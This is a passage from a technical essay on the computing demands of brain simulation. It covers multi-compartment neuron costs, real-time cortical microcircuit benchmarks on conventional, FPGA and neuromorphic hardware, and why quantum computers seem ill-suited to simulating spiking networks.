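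The number of operations gives a better comparison. The mouse simulation ran at 7.31 petaflops and took 32 seconds to simulate one second, so each simulated second needed 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or 26 billion per neuron. Cremonesi and Schürmann counted 230,000 for a point neuron in the K computer's network, so each neuron in the mouse simulation needed about 110,000 times as many. Their count for a multi-compartment neuron was 8.5 billion, about a third of the mouse simulation's.

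The Digital Brain used about a tenth of an exaflops of computing capacity and took at least 65 seconds per simulated second. Fugaku provided about four times that capacity and took half as long per simulated second, but simulated only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons. Each mouse neuron therefore took up roughly 20,000 times as much computing capacity. This ratio is smaller than the ratio of operations, probably because a program for point neurons spends even more of its time waiting for data.

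### Where the extra work comes from

A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one voltage and one equation. In a multi-compartment model, each compartment i has its own:

C dV_i/dt = Σ_j g_ij (V_j − V_i) − Σ_k g_k (V_i − E_k) + I_i(t)

C is the compartment's capacitance and V_i is its voltage. The first sum is the current from neighbouring compartments, which grows with the difference in voltage and with the conductance g_ij between them. The second sum is the current through the ion channels, where channels of type k have a conductance g_k and pull the voltage towards E_k. I_i(t) is the current from synapses.

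The channels open and close as the voltage changes. In the Hodgkin–Huxley model, the sodium conductance is a constant multiplied by m³h, where m and h are fractions between 0 and 1 that describe how far the channels' gates have opened. Each fraction has another equation:

dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V) m

The rates α and β depend on the voltage through exponential functions, which the program has to calculate or look up in a table. With sodium and potassium channels, a compartment has four changing quantities instead of one, and more types of channel add more.

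The voltage and the channels affect each other, so these equations have no simple exact solution like the one for the leaky integrate-and-fire model. The program has to approximate the solution in small time steps, often of 0.025 milliseconds, a quarter of the usual step for point neurons. Neighbouring compartments also affect one another within a step, so the program usually solves all their equations together, working from the tips of the branches to the cell body and back.

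With 450 compartments and time steps of 0.025 milliseconds, a neuron would need 1,800 times as many updates as a point neuron. The rest of the 110,000-fold difference, a factor of about 60, would have to come from more work per update. Some of this work is for synapses, because in Neulite a synapse's effect rises and then decays after each spike, and the program has to keep recalculating it.

Adding processors would do little to speed up the mouse simulation. Each core already handles an average of only 1.3 neurons, so dividing the work further would mean splitting individual neurons, whose compartments depend on one another at every step. A larger brain, however, would have more neurons to distribute across the added cores.

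### Larger brains at the same level of detail

Arkhipov told GeekWire that a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, "can fit" on Fugaku. The machine has about 5 petabytes of memory, or 850 kilobytes per macaque neuron. The multi-compartment neurons that Cremonesi and Schürmann studied took up 2.9 megabytes each, so Neulite would have to store its neurons much more compactly. Each node would also hold about 600 times as many neurons as in the mouse simulation. If the running time grew in proportion, one second of activity would take more than five hours to simulate.

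The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons and would need 4 × 10^20 operations per simulated second if each neuron took as much computation as in the mouse simulation. That simulation ran at about 1.8 per cent of its nodes' HPL speed. If LineShine ran at the same percentage, it would take about three hours to simulate one second of the human cortex. LineShine is only 38 per cent faster than Fugaku on HPCG, which better reflects how brain simulations use memory, and an estimate based on that benchmark is nearly 11 hours.

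### Learning, chemical signals and glia

Learning doesn't have to take much extra memory. On K, a synapse that could learn took up 24 bytes instead of 16. At that size, 100 trillion synapses would fill 2.4 petabytes, less than a quarter of the memory in the nodes that ran CerebroSim. Simple learning rules also change a synapse only when one of its two neurons fires. More realistic rules track the calcium that flows into each synapse. Updating the calcium level at every synapse in a human brain every 0.1 milliseconds would take at least 10^18 operations per simulated second, even if no neuron fired.

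The bigger problem is how long learning takes. According to Wang and Aimone, plasticity happens over seconds, while growing new neurons and restructuring synapses can take months. At the mouse simulation's speed, simulating a month of activity would occupy almost all of Fugaku for more than two and a half years.

Real synapses also transmit spikes unreliably, and Wang and Aimone point out that each one is an independent source of randomness. If a program draws a random number only when a spike arrives, simulating a human brain with an average firing rate of one spike per second takes about 10^14 random numbers per simulated second. CerebroSim's random number generator could in theory perform 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second on LineShine, so even at a few dozen operations per number, generating them would be a small part of the work.

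The computing power needed to simulate neuromodulators depends on how finely a model tracks them. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the brain uses hundreds of neuropeptides, a class of signalling molecules that can act much longer than ordinary transmitters. A program might track 100 such substances in cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, updating each concentration 100 times a second with ten operations per update. The mouse neocortex contains about 123,000 of these cubes, so the program would need 1.2 × 10^10 operations per second, half as many as for one detailed neuron. Calculating how the substances affect each neuron would take more operations. At the other extreme, Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap allowed a thousandfold increase in operations for tracking small molecules inside every compartment.

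The computing power needed to simulate glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is harder to estimate because researchers do not know which glial functions a model needs. The human brain has roughly as many non-neuronal cells as neurons, but many glial signals change over seconds rather than milliseconds, so a simple model could update glia less often than neurons.

Simulating a whole brain atom by atom is not feasible. Even on specialised computers, atomic simulations usually cover from less than a nanosecond up to a few microseconds, while an ion channel can take milliseconds to open. Zanichelli and colleagues expect these simulations to help indirectly, by supplying measurements for simpler models.

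### Size or complexity

Wang and Aimone ask whether the brain's size or its complexity will be the bigger challenge for simulation. They think added biological detail could raise the computing power needed far beyond what today's largest supercomputers can deliver, but admit they can only speculate about the size of the increase.

The mouse simulation supports their view that complexity will be the harder problem. A human brain has about 10,000 times as many neurons as the mouse model. Replacing point neurons with branching ones increased the computing capacity needed per neuron about 20,000 times, and the number of operations 110,000 times. The added detail therefore increased the computing needed by more than scaling up from a mouse cortex to a human brain would, even though the model left out active branches and learning.

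### Data as the main obstacle

The extra computing is worthwhile only if researchers know what to put into the model. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Arkhipov, conclude in *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) that the main barrier to better models is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

The worm *C. elegans* is their best evidence. Its wiring was first mapped in 1986, and a single graphics processor has more than enough computing power to simulate its roughly 300 neurons. Models of the worm now reproduce some basic behaviour, but nobody has a validated emulation. Researchers have recorded only about half of its neurons at once, and a wiring diagram does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how each cell responds.

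Data for mammals are much scarcer. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. It contains some 120,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the computer-traced shapes of only about 2 per cent of them. Checking a whole mouse brain this way could cost $1 billion or more, though newer AI methods may reduce the price greatly. Recordings of living mice cover about a million neurons at once, but usually too slowly to separate individual spikes. Researchers also rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same animal, and they need both to learn how wiring produces activity.

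Estimates of how fast neural recording improves range from fivefold to about fifteenfold per decade. Zanichelli and colleagues' summary gives a fivefold gain per decade since the 1980s, while their full report describes a roughly hundredfold gain since 2008, or about fifteenfold per decade. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that the number of simultaneously recorded neurons grew about a hundredfold in 25 years, or just over sixfold per decade. All of these rates are slower than the growth in supercomputer operations per dollar, which rose about 35-fold in a decade.

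More computing would still help with the shortage of data. Computers trace neurons in microscope images, and better tracing leaves less for people to check. Fitting a model to recordings also takes computing power, because the program has to repeatedly run the model, compare the result with the measurements and adjust the settings. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that this could require a lot of computing power but do not estimate how much, because the amount varies so much between models. If fitting the mouse cortex took 10,000 trial runs of ten simulated seconds each, it would occupy Fugaku for 37 days. Newer simulators can calculate which way to adjust each setting, which should reduce the number of runs. But faster fitting cannot make up for missing measurements, because very different settings can produce the same recorded activity.

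The two problems are also linked because nobody knows how much detail an emulation needs. Researchers can find out only by building models with different amounts of detail and testing them against good data. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and young zebrafish, whose brains are small enough to measure thoroughly and simulate without much computing power. If point neurons were sufficient, each neuron would need at least 20,000 times less computation, a reduction equivalent to about 30 years of falling computer prices at the rate seen between Roadrunner and El Capitan. If active branches and internal chemistry mattered, computing would remain a serious obstacle for large brains even with perfect data.

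### When emulation might arrive

In *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (2025), Jun Igarashi, a member of the Fugaku team, extrapolates trends in supercomputers, cell-type classification, wiring maps and large-scale recordings of brain activity. He estimates that a cellular-level simulation of a whole mouse brain could be possible around 2034 and of a marmoset brain around 2044, with a human brain probably later.

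Computing power is unlikely to be the limiting trend for the mouse. Its whole brain has about eight times as many neurons as the cortex model, and if Fugaku has room for a macaque brain, it has room for a mouse's. A marmoset has only about nine times as many neurons as a mouse, while the fastest supercomputers became more than a hundred times faster per decade between 2008 and 2022. Of the three biological trends, recording looks the most restrictive. Going from recording one million neurons to recording all 70 million in a mouse would take about 16 years at fifteenfold growth per decade, or 26 at fivefold growth. The 2034 date is therefore plausible only if partial recordings are enough for a simulation.

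Neuroscientists expect emulation to take much longer. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 of them, whose median predictions were about 2045 for *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The mouse date is three decades after Igarashi's, but he was predicting a cellular-level simulation, which does not have to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. Zanichelli and colleagues, who are more optimistic about small animals, think brains with fewer than a million neurons could be emulated within a decade, given a few hundred million dollars in funding.

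## A square millimetre of cortex in real time

Even a realistic model is of little use for studying learning if it runs too slowly. At a slowdown factor of 100, a simulated year takes a century. Senk and colleagues point out that running many simulations side by side often doesn't help, because researchers need the result of one to decide what to try next. The best evidence on how fast simulations can run comes from a small network that research groups have used as a benchmark since 2018. Its size is fixed, so groups use extra processors to run it faster rather than to simulate a larger network.

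### The microcircuit

In 2014 Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published a model of the cortex below one square millimetre of surface. Its 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons are arranged in four layers, each with excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and connected by about 0.3 billion synapses. About half of a cortical neuron's synapses come from outside this area, and the model replaces their input with random spikes or a constant current. According to *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021), this is the smallest network in which neurons can have a realistic 10,000 synapses each and a realistic one-in-ten chance of being connected. Larger models have only slightly more synapses per neuron, so above this size memory use grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons.

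A fast simulation is useful only if its activity is accurate. Tiny rounding differences grow until no two simulators produce the same spikes, so researchers instead compare statistics on how often neurons fire, how irregularly they fire, and how strongly their spikes are correlated.

The microcircuit is also harder to simulate in real time because clock speeds stopped rising. In each step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program has to update 77,169 neurons and make about 96,000 deliveries of a spike to a synapse. A single 3 GHz core running in real time would have 300,000 clock cycles for these tasks, or fewer than two per task. If clock speeds had kept rising after 2004 as they had before, one core would now have more than 1,000 cycles per task, which would probably be enough if memory had kept pace. Instead, programmers have to divide the network among many cores, which must exchange spikes.

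### Results from 2018 to 2026

In the table, a slowdown factor below 1 means the simulation ran faster than real time. The energy per synaptic event is the electricity used during the simulation divided by the number of times a spike reached a synapse. Several of the machines use FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

| Year | System | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Energy per synaptic event (microjoules) |
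|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | NEST | 24 processors | 2.5 | 9.9 |
| 2018 | NEST | 6 processors | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 6 boards | 20 | 5.9 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 12 boards | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2021 | NEST | 4 newer processors | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 2022 | IBM INC-3000 | 345 FPGAs | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | GeNN | 1 graphics card | 0.27 | 0.074 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 35 FPGAs | 0.05 | 0.048 |
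| 2024 | Fast SNN FPGA | 1 FPGA | 0.79 | 0.021 |
| 2026 | NeuroRing | 2 FPGAs | 0.83 | 0.073 |

Most of these figures come from the review by Senk and colleagues. Their table gives 4.4 microjoules for the 2018 SpiNNaker run, but the original paper reports 5.9 for that run and 4.4 for one of its NEST runs, so the table probably has the wrong run's figure. For the INC-3000, they measured 0.28 microjoules, replacing an estimate of 0.78 based on manufacturers' data sheets.

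In 2023, the neuroAIx cluster, built at RWTH Aachen University, set a speed record that still stood in the comparison published in *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026). At that speed, a simulated year takes 18 days. The NeuroRing system is about 17 times slower, but its two boards draw only 83 watts, while the figures for neuroAIx imply about 900. The two figures are not fully comparable, because Al Hafiz and Podobas counted only the boards' power, not the host computer's.

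They also measured the effect of adding hardware without enlarging the network. With half the microcircuit, a second FPGA made the simulation 1.43 times as fast but raised the energy per synaptic event from 49 to 84 nanojoules. On Dardel, a Swedish supercomputer with ordinary processors, a second node made the same network only 1.19 times as fast.

Some of the fast results rely on synapses that never change. The INC-3000 regenerates its synapses from random seeds, as CerebroSim does. Another study found that the benchmark's correlation statistics stay the same if every weight in a group is set to the group's average. A machine could therefore pass the benchmark without storing individual weights, but it could not simulate learning, which is the main reason for long runs.

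About 207,000 copies of the microcircuit would contain as many neurons as the human cortex. At neuroAIx's energy per event, running them all in real time would take about 9.5 megawatts, less than a quarter of what LineShine draws. This estimate leaves out the connections between the copies, which would double the number of synapses and carry spikes over much longer distances. A synaptic event in the brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules, so neuroAIx needs at least 60,000 times as much energy per event.

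### How SpiNNaker became 20 times faster

SpiNNaker, developed at the University of Manchester, has up to 18 small processor cores on each chip. Its designers planned for networks with 1,000 synapses per neuron and time steps of one millisecond, which are short enough for controlling robots. The microcircuit's synaptic currents decay with a time constant of half a millisecond, so simulating it requires shorter steps.

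van Albada, Rowley and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*, worked out how much this would slow the machine down. A core has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond. Under the original assumptions, it would spend about 20,000 of them on updating neurons and 180,000 on synapses. Steps of 0.1 milliseconds require ten times as many neuron updates, and a realistic 10,000 synapses per neuron require ten times as much synapse processing. The total comes to 2 million cycles, so the simulation has to run at least ten times slower than real time. Other overheads raised the factor to 20.

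Each synapse had to fit into 32 bits, with 16 for the weight and only four for the delay. Rounding changed a typical excitatory weight by one or two per cent, and delays longer than 1.6 milliseconds required additional cores. These limits hardly affected the results, since SpiNNaker's activity differed from NEST's about as much as two NEST runs with different random numbers differed from each other.

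A year later, *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* reported a slowdown factor of 1 on the same kind of chip. The developers split the processing of incoming spikes among several cores and chose starting voltages that avoided a burst of spikes in the first step. The new version used twice as many boards but only a tenth of the energy. For 12 hours, SpiNNaker finished every step within 0.1 milliseconds. Most of the other entries in the table meet a looser standard, because their speeds are averages over a whole run. A robot that reacts to its surroundings needs every step to finish on time, but someone studying learning only needs a high average speed.

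### The limit set by delays

A real-time simulation has 0.1 milliseconds for each step. On LineShine this is enough for 155,000 clock cycles, or for about 93 network hops of 1.07 microseconds, one after another. Both numbers shrink as the simulation gets faster:

| Speed | Time per step | Clock cycles at 1.55 GHz | Successive network hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real time | 100 microseconds | 155,000 | 93 |
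| 10 times faster | 10 microseconds | 15,500 | 9 |
| 100 times faster | 1 microsecond | 1,550 | fewer than 1 |

More processors can make up for the missing clock cycles, but they don't shorten the hops. If processors have to exchange spikes before they can continue, the slowdown factor cannot fall below

q_min = L / d

where L is the time an exchange takes and d is the shortest synaptic delay in the network. In the network on the K computer, d was 1.5 milliseconds. The microcircuit draws its delays at random, and the shortest last just one step of 0.1 milliseconds, so its processors have to exchange spikes after every step. Even if each exchange took only one hop on LineShine, the simulation could run at most 93 times faster than real time.

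An exchange among many processors takes several hops. In a common method, each processor passes on everything it has collected so far, and the amount doubles in each round, so the number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of participants, rounded up. For the 18,432 nodes that CerebroSim used, the exchange takes 15 rounds, or 16 microseconds. A network with the microcircuit's delays could then run at most about six times faster than real time, even if the computing took no time. Longer delays would raise this limit.

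A single graphics processor does not need a network, but it has a similar problem. Starting a small program on one takes at least 2.5 microseconds, according to Senk and colleagues, and the simulator GeNN starts four such programs in every step of the microcircuit simulation. These 10 microseconds per step alone prevent GeNN from running more than ten times faster than real time.

Delays also limit the size of a real-time simulation. *Real-time cortical simulations* (2018) found that the connections between processors determined the largest network its simulator could run in real time.

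### Zenke and Gerstner's limit

Zenke and Gerstner (2014), in *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, had described this problem before the race to speed up the microcircuit began. They modelled the running time T on n cores as

T = α/n + β⌈log₂ n⌉ + γ(n − 1)/n

The first term is the time for the computation, which the cores share. The second is the delay from successive messages, and the third is the time to move the data. The constants α, β and γ depend on the network and the machine. As n grows, the first term approaches zero, but the other two do not.

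Zenke and Gerstner tested networks of 4,000 and 25,000 neurons on up to four machines with 16 cores each. On a single machine, the smaller network sped up until it was using 12 of the 16 cores. When they spread it over all four machines, their own simulator, Auryn, became slower with every core they added, because it spent most of its time on communication. The larger network could not get much beyond five times real time. Communication was part of the reason, but delivering spikes also stopped getting faster as they added cores, and they suspected the cores were competing for access to memory.

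Learning made the simulations slower still, partly because it divided the work less evenly and left processors waiting longer for one another.

Zenke and Gerstner concluded that it would be difficult to exceed ten times real time on ordinary computers, and that going substantially faster would require special hardware. So far they have been right. The best result on conventional hardware in the table is 3.7 times real time, on a graphics card, and the only system to pass ten times, neuroAIx, uses specially designed circuits. The comparison is somewhat unfair to conventional hardware, because the microcircuit has nine times as many synapses as their larger network.

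But faster networks could raise the figure of ten. Their machines communicated over Ethernet, and they expected newer networks to cut the delays by a factor of five to ten before something else became the limit. Modern supercomputer networks have delays of around half a microsecond, which leaves room for higher speeds if the processors are fast enough. Senk and colleagues still think it will be difficult for conventional chips to reach ten times real time on the microcircuit without much better algorithms.

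### Végh's argument

The Hungarian computer scientist János Végh went further in *How Amdahl’s Law limits the performance of large artificial neural networks* (2019). He argued that processor-based simulators using the computing methods of the time "surely cannot simulate the whole brain", especially not in real time. In his view, a whole-brain simulation should include learning and development.

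He started from Amdahl's law, by which the part of a program that cannot be divided among processors limits its speedup. In his view, the time step of a simulation acts as a second clock, because no processor may begin the next step until it ticks. A step of one millisecond is a million times as long as a processor's clock cycle of about a nanosecond, so he multiplied the smallest possible indivisible share of the work by a million. For a ten-second simulation this came to one part in 10,000, which would limit the speedup to 10,000 however many processors the machine had. He also thought processors lost much of their time to context switching, in which a core leaves one task for another. His main evidence was that SpiNNaker and NEST had both run the microcircuit slower than real time.

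The SpiNNaker evidence held for about five months, until a real-time result in September 2019 on the same type of processor showed that the earlier slowdown had not been a fundamental limit. Végh also misread the paper he relied on, by van Albada and colleagues. Its figure of 20,000 cycles, or 10 per cent of the computing, was for the useful work of updating neurons on SpiNNaker. He took it as a sign of time lost to context switching on a general-purpose supercomputer.

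Most software simulators start each time step as soon as they finish the last one, rather than waiting for a timer as SpiNNaker does. neuroAIx computes a step that represents 100 microseconds in only 5.

*CerebroSim* provides a direct test of Végh's numbers. It reports a 3.8-fold speedup from quadrupling the nodes, to a total of 11.2 million cores. Under Amdahl's law, that is possible only if less than one part in 100 million of the work cannot be divided among cores. Végh estimated this share at one part in 10,000 for short runs and one in ten million for runs lasting hours, and either would have made the speedup much smaller.

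CerebroSim therefore contradicts Végh's claim that processors cannot simulate a network of this size. But it included no learning and its slowdown factor is unknown, so it does not settle the rest of his claims. Nobody has simulated a learning network the size of a human brain in real time. The main obstacles, however, are memory and network delays, not the ones Végh considered most important.

### How neuromorphic machines avoid some of the delays

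Neuromorphic machines rely more than conventional simulators on event-driven computing, in which an arriving spike triggers computation. On SpiNNaker, each spike travels as a small packet. Routers on the chips copy the packet to every chip that needs it, and the receiving core then fetches the relevant synapses. Processors do not have to gather spikes into large messages, and each core runs on its own timer instead of waiting for the others.

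But spikes can get lost, because the network discards packets meant for a core that stays busy for too long. In the 2018 version, many cores sent their spikes at the start of each step and overloaded the network. The developers solved this by giving each core a random waiting time and spreading its packets over half the step. SpiNNaker is also only partly event-driven, since it updates every neuron at every step.

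neuroAIx is specialised in a different way. It has dedicated circuits for updating neurons, and it fetches synapses straight from memory before they are needed. Extra links between distant boards reduce the number of hops a spike has to make.

BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, simulates neurons without time steps. Each neuron is an analogue circuit whose voltage physically follows the neuron's equation, about 10,000 times faster than in a living cell. At this speed, a year of brain time takes 53 minutes. A delay of 0.1 milliseconds in the brain becomes 10 nanoseconds on the chip, the time light takes to travel three metres. A single hop on LineShine's network would take 10.7 milliseconds of brain time, longer than most synaptic delays. BrainScaleS therefore has 384 chips on one uncut silicon wafer, with a network printed directly onto it. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse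 Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) describes the separate packet network, built around FPGAs, that carries spikes off the wafer.

One BrainScaleS wafer has nearly 200,000 neurons but only 44 million synapses, about a seventh of what the microcircuit needs. Researchers who ran the microcircuit on BrainScaleS in 2025 had to shrink it, so the result is not in the table above. They measured less than 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) gives formulas for the largest network that fits on a wafer without losing connections and how many synapses a denser network would lose.

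### Larger machines and their limits

The largest neuromorphic machines have far more neurons than BrainScaleS, but few synapses for each:

| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point (Intel, 2024) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | up to 2.6 kilowatts |
| Darwin Monkey (Zhejiang University, 2025) | over 2 billion | over 100 billion | about 50 | about 2 kilowatts |
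| Microcircuit, for comparison | 77,169 | 0.3 billion | 3,900 | – |

Intel says Hala Point can run all its neurons up to 20 times faster than real time. It has more synapses than a mouse's neocortex, but only enough for about 430 microcircuits, which would use 3 per cent of its neurons. Storing the 100 trillion synapses of a human brain would take about 780 such machines. Together they would draw 2 megawatts, a twentieth of LineShine's power, but spikes would have to travel between machines, which would bring back the delays.

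SpiNNaker2, the successor to SpiNNaker, has 152 cores on each chip. The largest planned machine, in Dresden, is designed to have about five million cores. Senk and colleagues expect SpiNNaker2 to be roughly ten times as energy-efficient as SpiNNaker. If so, it could run the microcircuit in real time on about 60 watts instead of nearly 600.

Memory is scarce on this hardware, and the more specialised a circuit is, the fewer models it can run. BrainScaleS has one type of neuron built into its silicon, and researchers had to replace the microcircuit's synapse model with the one the hardware provides. SpiNNaker's programmable cores let users change the neuron model but are less efficient than a fixed circuit. The software also takes more work. Optimising a program for SpiNNaker is less well understood than for ordinary processors, as *Building on models* explains, and can involve everything from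 the description of the network to the routing of its spikes.

Neuromorphic chips also depend on the same progress in manufacturing as other chips. Much of SpiNNaker2's expected advantage comes from moving from a 130-nanometre process to a 22-nanometre one. Senk and colleagues consider 100 times real time plausible for this kind of hardware if performance keeps rising with the number of transistors, which they assume grows with the square of the reduction in size. By this rule, neuroAIx would have to move from its 28-nanometre chips to a process of about 12 nanometres to reach that speed. Such processes have existed for years, but at that speed each simulation step would last only one microsecond, and the links between the boards would have to deliver every spike within that time.

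## Quantum computers as a way round the limits

With transistors shrinking so slowly, some researchers look to quantum computers for the next increase in computing power. *Canonical Quantization of a Memristive Leaky Integrate-and-Fire Neuron Circuit* (2025) starts from the premise that "Modern computing is reaching fundamental physical and architectural limits". It proposes combining the great computational power of quantum computers with the efficient structure of neuromorphic chips. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Spiking Neural Networks Using Quantum Algorithm*, expect quantum computers to make artificial neural networks both faster and larger. A brain simulation needs both speed and size. But quantum computers are faster only for certain problems, and simulating spiking neurons does not appear to be one of them.

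### Qubits, amplitudes and interference

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a superposition of the two, described by two numbers called amplitudes. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1 and ends the superposition. The probability of each result is the square of its amplitude's size. A group of n qubits has an amplitude for every possible string of n bits, which makes 2^n amplitudes:

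|ψ⟩ = Σ a_x |x⟩, where the probability of reading the string x is |a_x|²

Ten qubits have 1,024 amplitudes, and each additional qubit doubles the number. A measurement of n qubits still returns only n bits.

Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel each other. This is called interference. A common operation, the Hadamard gate, turns 0 into a superposition in which 0 and 1 both have amplitude 1/√2. It turns 1 into the same superposition, but with a minus sign on the amplitude of 1. After one Hadamard gate, a qubit that started as 0 gives a random result when measured. After two, the contributions to the result 1 are +1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, while the contributions to 0 add up to 1, so the qubit is certain to read 0.

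Quantum algorithms use interference to cancel wrong answers and reinforce right ones. This requires a problem with suitable structure, such as factoring a large number, which can be turned into finding the period of a repeating sequence. Without such structure, a quantum computer can evaluate every candidate answer in superposition, but a measurement returns one of them at random.

### Loading 100 trillion synapses

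The state of 47 qubits has 2^47, or about 140 trillion, amplitudes, which is enough to encode the weights of all 100 trillion synapses in a human brain. An ordinary computer needs 400 terabytes to store the same weights.

Loading the synaptic weights means setting 10^14 amplitudes to arbitrary values, which takes on the order of 10^14 operations. At one microsecond each, this would take 10^8 seconds, or just over three years. A measurement would then return 47 bits and destroy the superposition. Those bits would identify one synapse, picked at random with stronger synapses more likely to come up, but would not give its weight. Estimating all the weights would require at least 10^14 measurements, each after another three years of loading.

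*The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) makes the same point about quantum algorithms in general. Loading arbitrary data takes time proportional to its size, which may cancel the speedup, and reading out a complete quantum state can cancel much of it too.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) more generously assumes a future quantum computer that loads data through 10,000 qubits at once, at a total of one gigabit per second. Loading 400 terabytes would then take 37 days. A single graphics processor from 2020, at the 10,000 gigabits per second listed in the paper, could read the same amount in a little over five minutes.

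Loading would be much faster if a short formula generated the weights, because a quantum circuit can evaluate the formula for every synapse in superposition. But a formula, like CerebroSim's random seeds, could not supply learned weights or a particular person's wiring.

### Quantum memory

A quantum random access memory, or QRAM, would avoid loading the weights afresh for every calculation. Given a superposition of addresses, it returns a superposition of the data stored at them:

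Σ a_i |i⟩|0⟩ → Σ a_i |i⟩|x_i⟩

Here i is an address and x_i is the data stored there. In the leading design, a query passes through a branching tree of quantum switches. Each layer of the tree doubles the number of addresses, so 47 layers would be enough for one address per synapse, and query time would be roughly proportional to the number of layers. But *Resilience of quantum random access memory to generic noise* (2020) notes that the number of extra qubits grows in proportion to the size of the memory. With a memory for a human brain, the machine would need on the order of 100 trillion qubits instead of 47.

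Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory*, built a two-layer tree that could read four bits of data and a three-layer tree that could read eight. The fidelity, which is 1 for a perfect result, reached 0.80 for four bits and 0.60 for eight. In their simulations of up to nine layers, the error rate of each operation had to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers raised to the power of 2.7 to keep the fidelity constant. If this held for 47 layers, errors would have to be about 1,600 times rarer than in a three-layer tree with the same fidelity.

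*QRAM* (Jaques, 2023) distinguishes active memories, which need outside control during each query, from passive ones, which would not. It concludes that a cheap, scalable passive memory is unlikely with any existing proposal, and that active memories lose most of the quantum advantage in linear algebra. The comparison with ordinary computers is also unfair if only the quantum computer gets hardware for every piece of data. *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Statisticians and Data Scientists* (2021) reports critics' objection that an ordinary computer with equally parallel hardware could achieve similar speedups.

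### Slow operations and Grover's algorithm

Quantum operations fail far more often than those of an ordinary processor. To run long programs, engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit and repeatedly check them for errors, which slows each operation. Hoefler and colleagues assume 10 microseconds per logical operation, during which a 3 GHz processor completes 30,000 clock cycles.

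The gap is wider for arithmetic. In their design, multiplying two 16-bit floating-point numbers takes 200 logical operations in sequence, or two milliseconds, and occupies about 470 qubits, mostly to prepare special states that the operations use up. A machine with 10,000 logical qubits could therefore do 21 multiplications at a time, or 10,500 per second. They estimate that the graphics processor does 195 trillion per second, almost 19 billion times as many. A point neuron in the K computer's network needs about 230,000 operations per simulated second, so the quantum computer would take about 22 seconds to simulate one second of a single neuron.

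A quantum computer can be faster despite this only if its algorithm needs far fewer operations. Grover's algorithm finds one item among N unsorted ones in about (π/4)√N steps, while an ordinary search takes about N/2 on average. Each step of a brain simulation has to update every neuron, so it is not a search. But Grover's algorithm could in principle speed up the search for settings when researchers fit a model to recordings. It would need about 79 evaluations to find the best of 10,000 settings, if there were a way to recognise the best one.

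Hoefler and colleagues calculated when such a speedup pays. Suppose a quantum computer needs N evaluations and an ordinary one needs N², each with M operations. If an operation takes t_q on the quantum computer and t_c on the ordinary one, the quantum computer is faster when

N M t_q < N² M t_c, or N > t_q / t_c

An ordinary chip designed for the task could do 550 trillion 16-bit operations a second. For the quantum computer to catch up with it, N has to exceed 52 billion, which would take 58 days even with one operation per evaluation. Catching up within about two weeks would allow at most 0.2 operations per evaluation, whereas simulating ten seconds of the mouse cortex on Fugaku takes about 2 × 10^18 operations.

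They conclude that quadratic speedups like Grover's are not enough, as *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage* (2020) had also argued. A quartic speedup, where an ordinary computer needs N⁴ evaluations to match a quantum computer's N, would allow 2.8 million operations per evaluation, enough to simulate one point neuron for 12 seconds. These estimates favour the quantum computer, because they assume the ordinary computer has only one chip and ignore several of the quantum computer's overheads.

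### Linear equations and springs

Quantum algorithms offer much larger speedups for linear differential equations, in which each variable's rate of change is a weighted sum of the variables. For n equations that each involve only a few variables, the time needed to prepare a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to the solution grows only as a power of log n (Liu, Kolden and colleagues, 2020, *Efficient quantum algorithm for dissipative nonlinear differential equations*).

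Between spikes, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron follows a linear equation, which ordinary computers can solve with little computation. Delivering the spikes is the demanding part, and spikes are hard even to detect on a quantum computer. Quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes, so no gate can reset only the amplitudes that have passed a threshold. The program would have to measure the state to find out which neurons had fired, and each measurement returns the index of only one neuron. If the neurons in a human brain fire once per second on average, 8.6 million of them fire in every step of 0.1 milliseconds, so each step would require millions of measurements on freshly prepared states.

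The leak causes another difficulty because Liu and colleagues' algorithm takes longer as the solution shrinks relative to its starting size. After one second without input, the voltage of a neuron with a time constant of 10 milliseconds differs from rest by only e^−100, or about 4 × 10^−44, of the initial difference. Continuous input can prevent this decay.

Babbush, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential quantum speedup in simulating coupled classical oscillators*, found a proven exponential speedup for masses connected by springs, and listed models of neuron activity among the systems that coupled oscillators can describe. Each mass j obeys Newton's equation:

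m_j d²x_j/dt² = Σ_k κ_jk (x_k − x_j) − κ_jj x_j

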